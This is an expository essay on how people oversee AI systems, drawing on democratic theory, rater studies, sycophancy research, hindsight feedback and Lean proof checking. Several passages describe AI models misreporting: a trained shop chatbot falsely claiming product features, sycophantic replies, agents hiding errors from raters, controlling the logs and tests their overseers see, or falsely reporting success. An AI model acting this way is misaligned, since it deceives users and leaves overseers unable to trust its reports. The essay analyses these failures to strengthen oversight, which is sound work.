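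These replies work only for results that voters notice. Landa and Pevnick themselves expect elections to guide policy in a few prominent areas and to keep general welfare above a certain floor. They also acknowledge evidence from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that American voters often adopt the policy positions of their party's leaders, although politicians seem to follow voters when an issue attracts unusual attention. If a pension fund is slowly running out of money, voters may have no more control over the people managing it than they would over an assembly chosen by lot. Lafont's objection therefore still applies to harms that are slow or hard to see.

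### Are even modest demands too much?

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that many voters can't do what elections require of them, but he would change the electorate rather than the task. He defends epistocracy, in which more competent citizens have more political power, for example through an exam that people must pass before they can vote. Landa and Pevnick report that Brennan concedes this would be unjust, since reasonable people would disagree about who counts as competent, but thinks it is more unjust to impose incompetent voters' decisions on everyone.

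The blog 200-Proof Liberals (2021) argues that voters fail even at the easier task of choosing a good politician. Perhaps that is all they need to do, just as a patient can choose a good doctor without understanding medicine. But the blog cites research by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger as showing that people who know little about a subject are also bad at recognising who knows more. Asked to pick an expert, they tend to choose someone only slightly more competent than themselves.

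This is a problem for any theory that relies on voters to spot talent, but Landa and Pevnick's argument from incentives doesn't need them to. Even if all the candidates were equally able, officials would have a reason to work hard as long as voters rewarded good results. Christiano adds that groups tend to do better after they gain the vote. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that southern states restored educational and other resources to Black citizens and poor whites fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Christiano doesn't consider the evidence that votes caused such gains conclusive, but that evidence is hard to explain if voters can't advance their interests at all.

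Choosing better-informed voters could also make decisions worse. The philosopher David Estlund's "demographic objection" is that voters selected for their education would come disproportionately from certain races and classes, and that their shared biases could outweigh their knowledge.

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels challenge the assumption that voters can at least judge results. They argue that voters punish governments for events no government controls, such as droughts and floods. Their most famous example is the 1916 presidential election, in which they found that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach communities after a series of shark attacks. They also argue that voters respond to economic growth shortly before an election and largely ignore the rest of the term.

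The shark example is disputed. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), examined fatal shark attacks throughout US history and found little evidence that they hurt incumbents. Punishing officials for bad luck can also be less foolish than it looks. Landa and Pevnick compare it to strict liability, which makes people legally responsible for harm even if they weren't at fault. Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good result from 40% to 70%, and voters re-elect officials only after good results. Three in ten hard-working officials will lose their jobs through bad luck, but hard work still raises an official's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points.

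This reply doesn't help if voters have short memories, because officials can then neglect their work for three years and make an effort in the fourth. Retrospective judgment is therefore most useful when results arrive soon and depend substantially on what the officials did.

### From voters to AI overseers

Most objections to choosing the judges don't apply to people who rate AI outputs. Nobody has a right to that job, and a company can test, train, pay and replace the people who do it. But Estlund's worry about shared biases remains. If 40 contractors passed the same screening test, they may share blind spots that their agreement won't reveal.

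A company also decides how much time and help its raters get. If a rater can't judge a program in ten minutes, the company can ask an easier question, or allow two hours and provide a way to run it. The InstructGPT team changed the question when it stopped asking raters about potential harm. More time wouldn't have helped much, because the raters had no way to find out how people would use the outputs.

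One of 40 raters has far more influence on a model than one voter has on an election, but may not be accountable to anyone if the company never rechecks the ratings. Landa and Pevnick cite an experiment suggesting that people decide more selfishly when their choice is more likely to matter and they aren't accountable for it. A rater who is paid by the item and decides selfishly would work fast to earn more.

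In training, too, raters who guess do less harm than raters who defer to the reports. Suppose that raters compare two reports on the same broken program, one admitting failure and the other falsely claiming success. Three in ten raters discover the truth and prefer the honest report. If the other seven guess, the honest report wins 65% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward about 0.6 higher. Training still favors honesty, but more slowly. If those seven believe what they read and prefer the report of success, the false report wins 70% of the comparisons and gets a reward about 0.85 higher, so training favors false reports instead.

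Elections give politicians a reason to look good as well as to do good, but they happen every few years and involve few candidates, whereas training can try vast numbers of outputs and reinforce whatever scores well. A rater's past accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to their future accuracy. If raters catch nine in ten faulty answers before training, and each round of training doubles the ratio of faulty answers that fool them to those that don't, that ratio goes from 1:9 to 16:9 in four rounds. The same raters, working just as carefully, would then miss 64% of the faulty answers.

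Giving raters more to look at can make this worse. Landa and Pevnick argue that politicians are most tempted to pander to moderately informed voters, who see what politicians do but are poor judges of which policies work. Voters who notice only the results are harder to pander to. Similarly, a rater who skims code without fully understanding it may reward tidy formatting and confident comments, while a rater who only runs the program won't. But an AI system can hide its errors from a rater who judges only by results, as in the earlier example of the failed installation.

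Raters also rarely live with the results. A contractor who approves a bug fix will probably never use the program, whereas the developer who asked for the fix will notice if the program crashes again next week. Retrospective judgment therefore suits people who use a deployed system better than people who rate outputs for training. The developer can also usually tell whether the fix caused the crash more easily than a voter can tell whether the government caused a recession. But when judging the fix, the developer may miss a fault that takes a year to appear, much as voters may overlook the early years of a government's term.

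Voters get a lot of help from opposition parties and journalists, who have strong reasons to find and publicise a government's mistakes. A rater comparing two answers from the same model has no such help, because neither answer includes criticism of the other and both may contain the same error. Lippmann's test of inquiry is weak here too, because a model can end every answer by inviting the reader to check it. The ban on incumbents controlling elections applies more closely, since an agent shouldn't control the log, the final tests or the choice of what the overseer sees.

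The threat of discovery also works differently on a model than on officials, who may behave well because they expect that somebody could investigate, even if nobody does. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the scores its outputs actually receive, so an audit that never takes place does not directly train it to report honestly. Suppose that a false report of success scores one point more than an honest report of failure when nobody checks, and that auditors check one report in ten and always detect a false one. The false report still scores higher on average unless it scores at least nine points less than the honest one when caught.

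## Preferences and values as questions for people

A rater who can't tell whether a program works can still say which of two replies they prefer. Questions about what people want, value and experience are the most natural ones for them to answer unaided, since nobody else seems better placed to answer. Philosophers call this first-person authority. What someone sincerely says about their own mind, such as that a reply annoyed them, normally counts for more than anyone else's guess, including an AI system's.

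### Are people right about their values by definition?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Human-AI Complementarity* to explain why AI developers will still need people once AI systems are better raters. In their fact-checking experiments, their AI rater already beat the typical person, but they argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about preferences. A system may become good at predicting what people want, but it probably can't do so in completely new situations without consulting them.

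Bridgers, Jain and colleagues also summarised the work in a forum post, where Charlie Steiner commented that people give different answers in different contexts, and that someone has to interpret those answers before they can guide a decision. One person's answers can also conflict. Someone trying to give up gambling may click on every betting tip but, when asked, say that an assistant should ignore those clicks. If people were always right about their values, both the clicks and the stated preference would have to be right.

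Bridgers replied that people can be wrong about their values in practice, for example under time pressure. The definitional claim is only that nothing is a human value unless humans hold it, and that an action no human would endorse even under the best conditions isn't in line with human values. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this and suggested saying instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard it is to get that information from them, and Steiner agreed with that much.

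They still disagreed about what to do when people are inconsistent. Bridgers would improve the conditions for judgment by allowing time to deliberate, including people from a wider range of backgrounds, and using AI to help work out what a stated value implies. Steiner doubts that any conditions are neutral, because people's conclusions shift with what they have read and how somebody framed the argument. He would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for the inconsistency. If a system could accurately predict a committee's verdict on a proposal, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate.

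That is a good reply, because we have only the system's word that people would approve until someone compares its predictions of approval with what people decide. But Steiner is right that the definition doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting answers to use.

People can also lose track of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI replies and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

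The page never showed the two replies side by side, and the conversations weren't the participants' own. The result may therefore reflect how little people remember of choices that don't matter to them, and they may have known which reply they preferred while reading both. Nine participants who hadn't reported any swap described the trick in a later questionnaire, so some may have noticed it without saying so. The experiment gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than their preferences, since they readily justified choices they hadn't made.

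### Desires and facts

People who know exactly what they want may still not know what is good for them. In *Democratic Representatives as Epistemic Intermediaries*, Fuerstein (2019) describes a person's interests as both desire-dependent and fact-dependent. They are desire-dependent because what is good for someone depends largely on what they care about. Being able to practise a religion, for example, matters to believers because they believe. Interests are fact-dependent because they also depend on facts that the person may have wrong. Penicillin is bad for someone who is allergic to it, even if they want it and think it will help. Similarly, factory workers may support a tariff that ends up making them worse off.

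Experts don't know all the relevant facts either. Fuerstein, who served on a neighbourhood zoning committee in Minneapolis, points out that residents often know things about their area that planners don't. So the distinction doesn't simply assign questions of value to ordinary people and questions of fact to experts. Three ratings show how the distinction applies to AI outputs.

The judgment "I prefer this tone" depends almost entirely on the rater's desires. The rater can observe the tone in the reply without believing anything the system says. But the rater is an authority only on their own preference, not on how a stranger who wrote about a bereavement would take the reply. Someone who enjoys a joking assistant at first may also tire of it within days.

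**"This advice is good for me."** Suppose an assistant recommends a savings fund because the fees are low and the customer can withdraw money at any time. The customer knows that they hope to buy a flat in two years and that losing money would keep them awake at night, but they may know nothing about the fund except what the assistant told them. If the assistant had written that early withdrawals carry a large penalty, they would have rejected it. The customer sincerely approves of the advice, but their approval depends on the assistant's description of the fund.

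**"This policy treats people fairly."** Fuerstein asks whether a local park should have tennis courts or a swimming pool. Even if most residents want tennis courts, their preference may not settle the question, because poorer residents may have nowhere to swim or another neighbourhood may have a stronger claim to the money. A rater can't learn what other people want by introspection, and also needs facts about who can already swim where. The rater can still say how much the lack of a pool should count against the majority's wishes. First-person authority guarantees that the rater holds this moral view, but the view may still be wrong.

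### Approval in the moment

Many rating systems use whether someone likes a reply as evidence that it was good for them. But a person can like a sycophantic reply very much even when it is bad for them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

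They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an endorsing or a critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again.

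Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much.

Every reply in these experiments either endorsed or disapproved, so the results don't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The live chats are also weak evidence of harm because some participants may have been in the right. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study. The imagined disputes are better evidence because a crowd had found them at fault, although the participants had less at stake. Endorsement raised the ratings people gave in both kinds of dispute, so that finding doesn't depend on who was right.

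OpenAI had the same problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

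The users were probably right about what they liked, but OpenAI mistakenly took their liking as a sign that the model was ready. The testers were also reporting an impression, but they could compare the model with earlier ones, which they had long experience with, and with OpenAI's written description of how a model should behave, which they knew.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that comparing replies within a single session favours agreement and reassurance, even when disagreement or some discomfort would be better for the person in the long run. One possible remedy is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out.

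### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy, which they call hindsight feedback, in *RLHS*. Their main setting is an online shop, where a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them and then buys one or none.

The researchers calculated the benefit to the customer using the list of features, not the customer's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who pays $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television costs $900 scores 0.5.

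The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation and others on ratings given after a simulated purchase and its result. With immediate ratings, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18.

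Two hundred people then shopped with chatbots trained in these two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the honest chatbot and the misleading one almost equally right after the conversation. They could tell the two apart only after they learned whether the product met their requirement.

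These people tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the training feedback. A single language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The study therefore shows that hindsight can produce a better shopping assistant, but it doesn't show that human raters would give equally useful feedback after reading simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing what the two kinds of rating estimate:

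immediate rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes that the customer expects

hindsight rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes that the simulator predicts

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the customer more hopeful. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, a glowing description of a television can't improve the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulator makes mistakes. When the researchers used the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, the average benefit was slightly lower, at 0.12, but still positive.

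How far ahead the rater needs to look depends on how long the effects last. Suppose that each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, and that the benefit in any period can vary by at most R. Liang and colleagues show that a rater who sees N periods ahead misses at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this comes to 9 for a rater who sees nothing of what follows, 3.1 for one who sees ten periods, and 0.05 for one who sees fifty. A short simulation may be enough to judge advice about a television, but not advice about a career.

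The formula measures only what comes after the simulation ends, and the simulation itself may be wrong. A rater who reads that the television turned out to lack 8K is relying on the simulator's prediction, without having seen the television, and would give the opposite verdict if the simulator had predicted the opposite result.

Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the reward for overselling, but it doesn't correct the simulator's wrong predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a herbal supplement cures insomnia, an assistant that recommends the supplement will get good hindsight ratings, and training will make the recommendation more common. If the assistant and the simulator are the same model, they will probably share the error. In the shop example, anyone could check the result against the list of features, but no such list exists for advice about a quarrel between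 friends.

This dependence isn't undue if somebody has compared the simulator's predictions with what happened to real people in similar cases. Overseers can also ask real users again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for methods that track how people's judgments change as they live with the results. That takes longer, and Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to the real consequences of bad advice is costly and ethically difficult.

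### When raters disagree

Two raters can disagree about whether they like a product's colour without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether it has 8K resolution, one of them is mistaken. The scores in a rating project usually show only that the raters disagree, not which kind of disagreement it is. Wu cites research that found disagreements with systematic causes, rather than random noise, in more than 30% of examples.

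Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some ratings don't express a preference at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Raters may do the same with a routine greeting, which gives them nothing to prefer. They may also interpret the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third.

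A project can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Ask the same people again later, with the replies in a different order. Someone whose answers change at random has no stable preference on the question.
2. Ask what they took the question to mean. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.
3. Give everyone the same relevant facts, from a source other than the system. If they now agree, their disagreement was about the facts.

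Any disagreement that remains after these checks is probably a real difference in values or taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks like the first two, and the third follows from Fuerstein's distinction.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Some people waver because they see merit in both sides, and removing them could leave only the raters with the firmest opinions.

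Mistakes about close calls seem to harm training the most. Wu reversed 30% of the choices in a set of training data. The reward model learned almost nothing from the data when the reversed choices were those with the smallest gap between the two replies, but it still learned most of what it could when they were the clearest ones.

Real differences in preference need to be handled differently from mistakes. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer a blunt tone and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the blunt tone a reward about 0.4 higher, as it would if every user slightly preferred bluntness. Reinforcement learning then makes the model blunter for everybody. A company can let each user choose a tone, and OpenAI acknowledged after withdrawing its update that one default can't suit 500 million people. But a public policy can't be different for each person. A majority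 of raters can say what they think is fair, but their answers can't represent the interests of the people who would lose out.

### Value questions that people can answer

People can answer a question about values well when it concerns their own desires or experience, or when it asks for their moral view of a situation whose facts someone else has established. Many other questions about values can be reworded to meet one of these conditions.

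| Asks too much | A person can answer | Someone else must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right tone? | Which tone do you prefer for a reply to your own question? | What other users prefer |
| Is this fund good for you? | If the fund charges 0.3% a year and you can withdraw at any time, does it suit your plans? | The fee and the withdrawal rules |
| Was this good advice? | Three months later, are you glad that you followed it? | Whether other advice would have worked better |
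| Is this park plan fair? | If 2,000 residents have no pool within an hour's journey, is it acceptable to build tennis courts instead? | How many residents lack a pool, and what they want |

An "if" clause lets people give their own judgment without vouching for the facts, but whoever writes it can steer the answer by choosing which facts to include. If the AI system under review writes the clause, the rater is relying on that system's choice of facts. The wording matters even when the facts are complete. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A project can show both versions to some of its raters, and if their answers change, it shouldn't treat either answer as their settled view.

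## What makes a claim checkable

Someone has to check that a savings fund really charges 0.3% a year before a customer can rely on that figure. A claim is checkable if a given overseer can test it with an acceptable amount of time, effort and money, using means the AI system does not control.

The same claim can be checkable for one overseer and not for another. A developer can run a program to see whether it handles empty lists, while a manager who can't run it has to ask someone. The developer can't check the claim independently either if the program runs only in a test environment that the agent built and can alter.

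An acceptable cost depends on what is at stake. A check is worth making when

chance that the claim is false × chance that the check reveals it × loss from accepting a false claim > cost of the check

Suppose one in ten of an agent's fixes fails, and each missed failure takes up five hours of the developer's time. Testing a fix is then worth up to 30 minutes if the test catches every failure, and up to 15 minutes if it catches half. A contractor who rates the same fix loses nothing if it fails, so they have little reason to check it unless the company pays for their time.

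### Inspection, use and neither

Economists sort the qualities of products by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can judge before they buy, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. A shopper can see the style of a dress in the shop but has to eat a brand of tinned tuna to know how it tastes. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. A patient who has their appendix removed recovers in the same way whether or not it was diseased.

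A coding agent's work has qualities of all three kinds. A developer can see at once whether a change affects one file or twenty, and will learn from using the program whether it still crashes. But suppose the agent says it rewrote a module because the old one was beyond repair. If the new module works, the developer may never find out whether the rewrite was necessary.

These categories depend on the buyer's knowledge and tools. A pathologist could examine the appendix, and a second programmer could try to repair the old module. Darby and Karni argued that such information costs extra, so most buyers don't get it.

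The timing of a rating therefore limits what a rater can judge. Without help, a rater who scores an answer minutes after it arrives can judge only its search qualities. If asked again three months later, as in hindsight feedback, the rater can also judge its experience qualities. Judging credence qualities takes an expert or a suitable tool, however long the rater waits.

### Why checking is often cheaper than producing

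A reader can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, even if it took an hour to solve, by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Similarly, finding a factor of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how anyone found it.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". No one knows whether a computer can also quickly solve all of them, a question called P versus NP.

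Often only one of the possible answers to a question is easy to check. A reader can confirm that a sudoku has a solution by checking the completed grid an AI system provides, but to confirm that it has no solution, the reader must follow an argument that covers every possibility.

A report of "no security holes" has the same problem. According to Ghanem, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that organisers had planted in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A scanner with an independent 86% chance of finding each flaw would find all the flaws in a program with ten of them only 22% of the time.

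A clean scan can still be good evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a program has a flaw. If the scanner misses 14% of flaws, a clean result lowers that chance to about 6%. This assumes that the scanner finds the agent's own flaws as reliably as planted ones. Ghanem proposes comparing the miss rates for the two kinds of flaw to see whether the scanner tends to miss the same flaws as the agent. If the scanner misses 42% of the agent's own flaws, a clean result lowers the chance only to 15%.

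Long-run effects are hard to check. Nobody can observe today whether a program will be easy to maintain in three years, and by then many other people may have changed it. An overseer can get an answer sooner from a simulation, but then has to rely on the simulation being accurate.

Only experts can easily check some claims. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group needs shared terms and enough information to solve the problem. The person with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A patient reading an AI system's interpretation of a heart scan often knows too little to tell whether it is correct, however clearly the system explains it.

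Claims about a system's inner states are even harder to check. When a system says "I was not trying to mislead you", an overseer can't observe what it intended, just as the InstructGPT team couldn't observe what its model believed.

Checking an AI system's work can also take longer than producing it. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model used an average of about three hours of computing for each solution it found. A mathematician could easily need longer to check one.

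The table below applies these distinctions to common claims. The costs are rough guesses for a small project and a competent developer or reader.

| Claim | How an overseer can check it | Cost | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I changed only these two files." | Compare the whole project before and after | Seconds | That the agent changed nothing outside the project |
| "All tests pass." | Run the tests in a clean copy | Minutes | That the tests would catch the fault |
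| "I fixed the bug." | Repeat the steps that caused the crash, with the old code and the new | Minutes to an hour | That no other steps cause it |
| "This is what you asked for." | The user tries it on real work | Minutes to days | That it suits needs the user hasn't met yet |
| "The crash came from an empty list." (a diagnosis) | Try empty and non-empty lists in the old code | Under an hour | That nothing deeper is wrong |
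| "This summary is faithful to the report." | Read the report, or compare a random sample of its pages | Up to the time the summary was meant to save | Whatever is in the unread pages |
| "This article supports my claim." (a citation) | Read the quoted passage and the text around it | Minutes | That the article is right |
| "I found no security holes." | Use an independent scanner, then hire a specialist | Hours to weeks | That no flaw escaped both |
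| "This will be easy to maintain." | Wait, and record how long later changes take | Years | That other designs wouldn't have been better |
| "I was not trying to mislead you." | Check the agent's factual statements, but not its intention | Varies | The intention |

How easily people can check an AI system's claims depends partly on what the system provides with them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI systems for scientific research and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a particular result.

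Citations let a reader check only part of an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reader can check what a source says but not how a system weighed conflicting sources. They cite tests in which legal research tools that looked up documents still produced false information in 17–34% of queries.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Until recently, a reader who wanted to check a long proof had to follow the argument or trust someone who had. A proof checker removes most of that work. One widely used example is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics:

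1. The author writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The author writes the proof as a series of exact steps.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but Lean flags the gap. A reader can also have Lean list every axiom that the proof uses.

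Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof no matter who wrote it, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author's argument. The reader does need to run the checker, or have someone other than the AI system run it, because the system's own report that Lean accepted the proof could be false.

When OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August 2026, it listed the main theorems and the axioms they used. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking whether the Lean version matches the mathematics has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

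OpenAI's October release gives some evidence that proof checking matters. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and Zvi reports that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

Lean can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof, written with an AI model, that a six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. An OpenAI researcher then proved a version of the result formally. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that the formal version was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but that they had only begun to digest the original proof and relate it to the formal one.

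### What Lean checked in the 9/4 result

Matrices are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer. Xataka calculates that for grids with 1,024 rows, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or approach as the grids grow. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that this exponent is exactly 9/4.

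Describing methods that get arbitrarily close to 9/4 is enough to show that the exponent is at most 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof of this half showed that such methods exist without giving one. Later that month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit construction.

A proof that the exponent is at least 9/4 has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI's November paper does this by contradiction, showing that a faster method would let someone test lists for repeated entries with networks smaller than a proven minimum.

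Lean has checked some of these statements but not all of them. In the table, a circuit is a fixed sequence of operations.

| Statement | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|
| For complex numbers, the exponent is at most 9/4 | Yes, in the October release |
| The exponent is at least 9/4 for circuits that add, subtract and multiply | Yes |
| The exponent is at least 9/4 even if circuits can also divide | Reports disagree |
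| For every n from 2 upwards, a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions | No |
| A circuit of logic gates that tests a list for repeats must grow faster than the list | Not fully |

Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites OpenAI's documentation as limiting the formal proof to circuits without division. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the formal proof allows division, and adds that three proof checkers accepted the division-free version in an outside audit. The disagreement makes little difference to the mathematics, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division can't lower the exponent for real or complex numbers. But anyone who uses that theorem to cover division is relying on something other than OpenAI's Lean proof.

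The bound for every n is the easiest one to explain because it gives a specific number. For grids with 1,024 rows, no circuit can use fewer than about 3 million multiplications and divisions. Xataka uses this bound to explain the result, as does Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). But Lean hasn't checked it, so a reader has to follow OpenAI's short argument or trust it. OpenAI derives the bound from the exponent by arguing that someone with a method that used fewer operations for one size could apply it repeatedly to blocks of larger grids, which would push the exponent below 9/4.

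A proof checker can test a theorem that someone has written down, but it can't identify which steps of a proof deserve to be theorems of their own. The bound on testing lists was a step in the proof, and OpenAI didn't announce it as a separate result. Two outside researchers, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir, recognised its importance while reading the paper. Infobae reports that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the result about matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean proof doesn't fully cover it.

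Two months before OpenAI's November paper, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published a preprint claiming that the exponent is 2. A reader who can't follow either argument can still reject Sun's claim, because Lean has accepted a proof that contradicts it. The reader only needs to know that the formal theorem means what OpenAI says it means.

### From a correct proof to the right statement

A proof checker can't tell whether the author wrote down the theorem they intended. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on cause and effect, lists several ways in which a fully checked proof can fail an expert's review:

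- A definition is too narrow. Suppose someone defined a method of matrix multiplication as one that calculates each entry separately. Lean could then accept a proof that the exponent is 3. The proof would be valid but would say nothing about Strassen's method, which saves work by sharing calculations between entries.
- No case satisfies the assumptions. "Every number that is above 5 and below 3 is prime" is true, because there are no such numbers.
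- The author has turned an unproven step into an axiom. Lean will show the axiom to anyone who asks for the list, but a reader still has to notice that it shouldn't be there.

Mistakes in translating results into formal statements are common enough to matter. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean and proved every result without gaps. Four experts then compared 494 formal statements with the originals and found that 473, or 95.7%, were faithful. The other 21 came from seven papers. The system could revise statements while trying to prove them, and adding an assumption can make a difficult theorem easy. Experts should therefore compare the final statements with the originals, even if someone approved an earlier version.

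People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that its authors translated by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers judged translations of textbook statements, and Lean later showed that a majority of the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful ones.

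A proof checker therefore leaves people with a much shorter task, but not always an easy one. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that shortens it further by finding the definitions that affect a theorem's meaning, so that people can concentrate on those. Readers can skip a definition that appears only inside a proof, because a mistake in its meaning can't change what the theorem says.

Software has the same gap between specification and intention. Formal proof leaves open a question that a reader raised in a comment on Cook (2026), *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*: "did I write down the right thing?" Suppose a bank asks for a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in its accounts. A program that ignores every transfer request satisfies this requirement, and so does one that sends the money to the wrong customer.

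The bank can find such problems by looking for a bad program that meets the specification. In this case, it would then add a requirement that the sender's balance fall by the requested amount and the named recipient's rise by the same amount. As the commenter notes, it is easier to revise a statement and try again when proofs take less work. But someone at the bank still has to decide what the program should do, and Ghanem argues that people should keep this authority over the specification.

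### Explanations as aids to checking

An AI system's explanation can give an overseer something easier to check than the original question, but it can also just make the answer more persuasive. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve a person's decisions only if they help the person verify the answer, and that this is why experiments on AI explanations had produced mixed results.

Highlighting the text behind an answer can help a reader check some answers but mislead them about others. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may agree, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights in the review may accurately show which words influenced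 the system without showing whether its answer is right.

Fok and Weld's measure of success is whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. This is possible even with a very inaccurate system if people can recognise its correct answers. In one of their examples, a person gets 80% of questions right and the system gets 10% right. If the person accepts the system's answers when they are correct and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to

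0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

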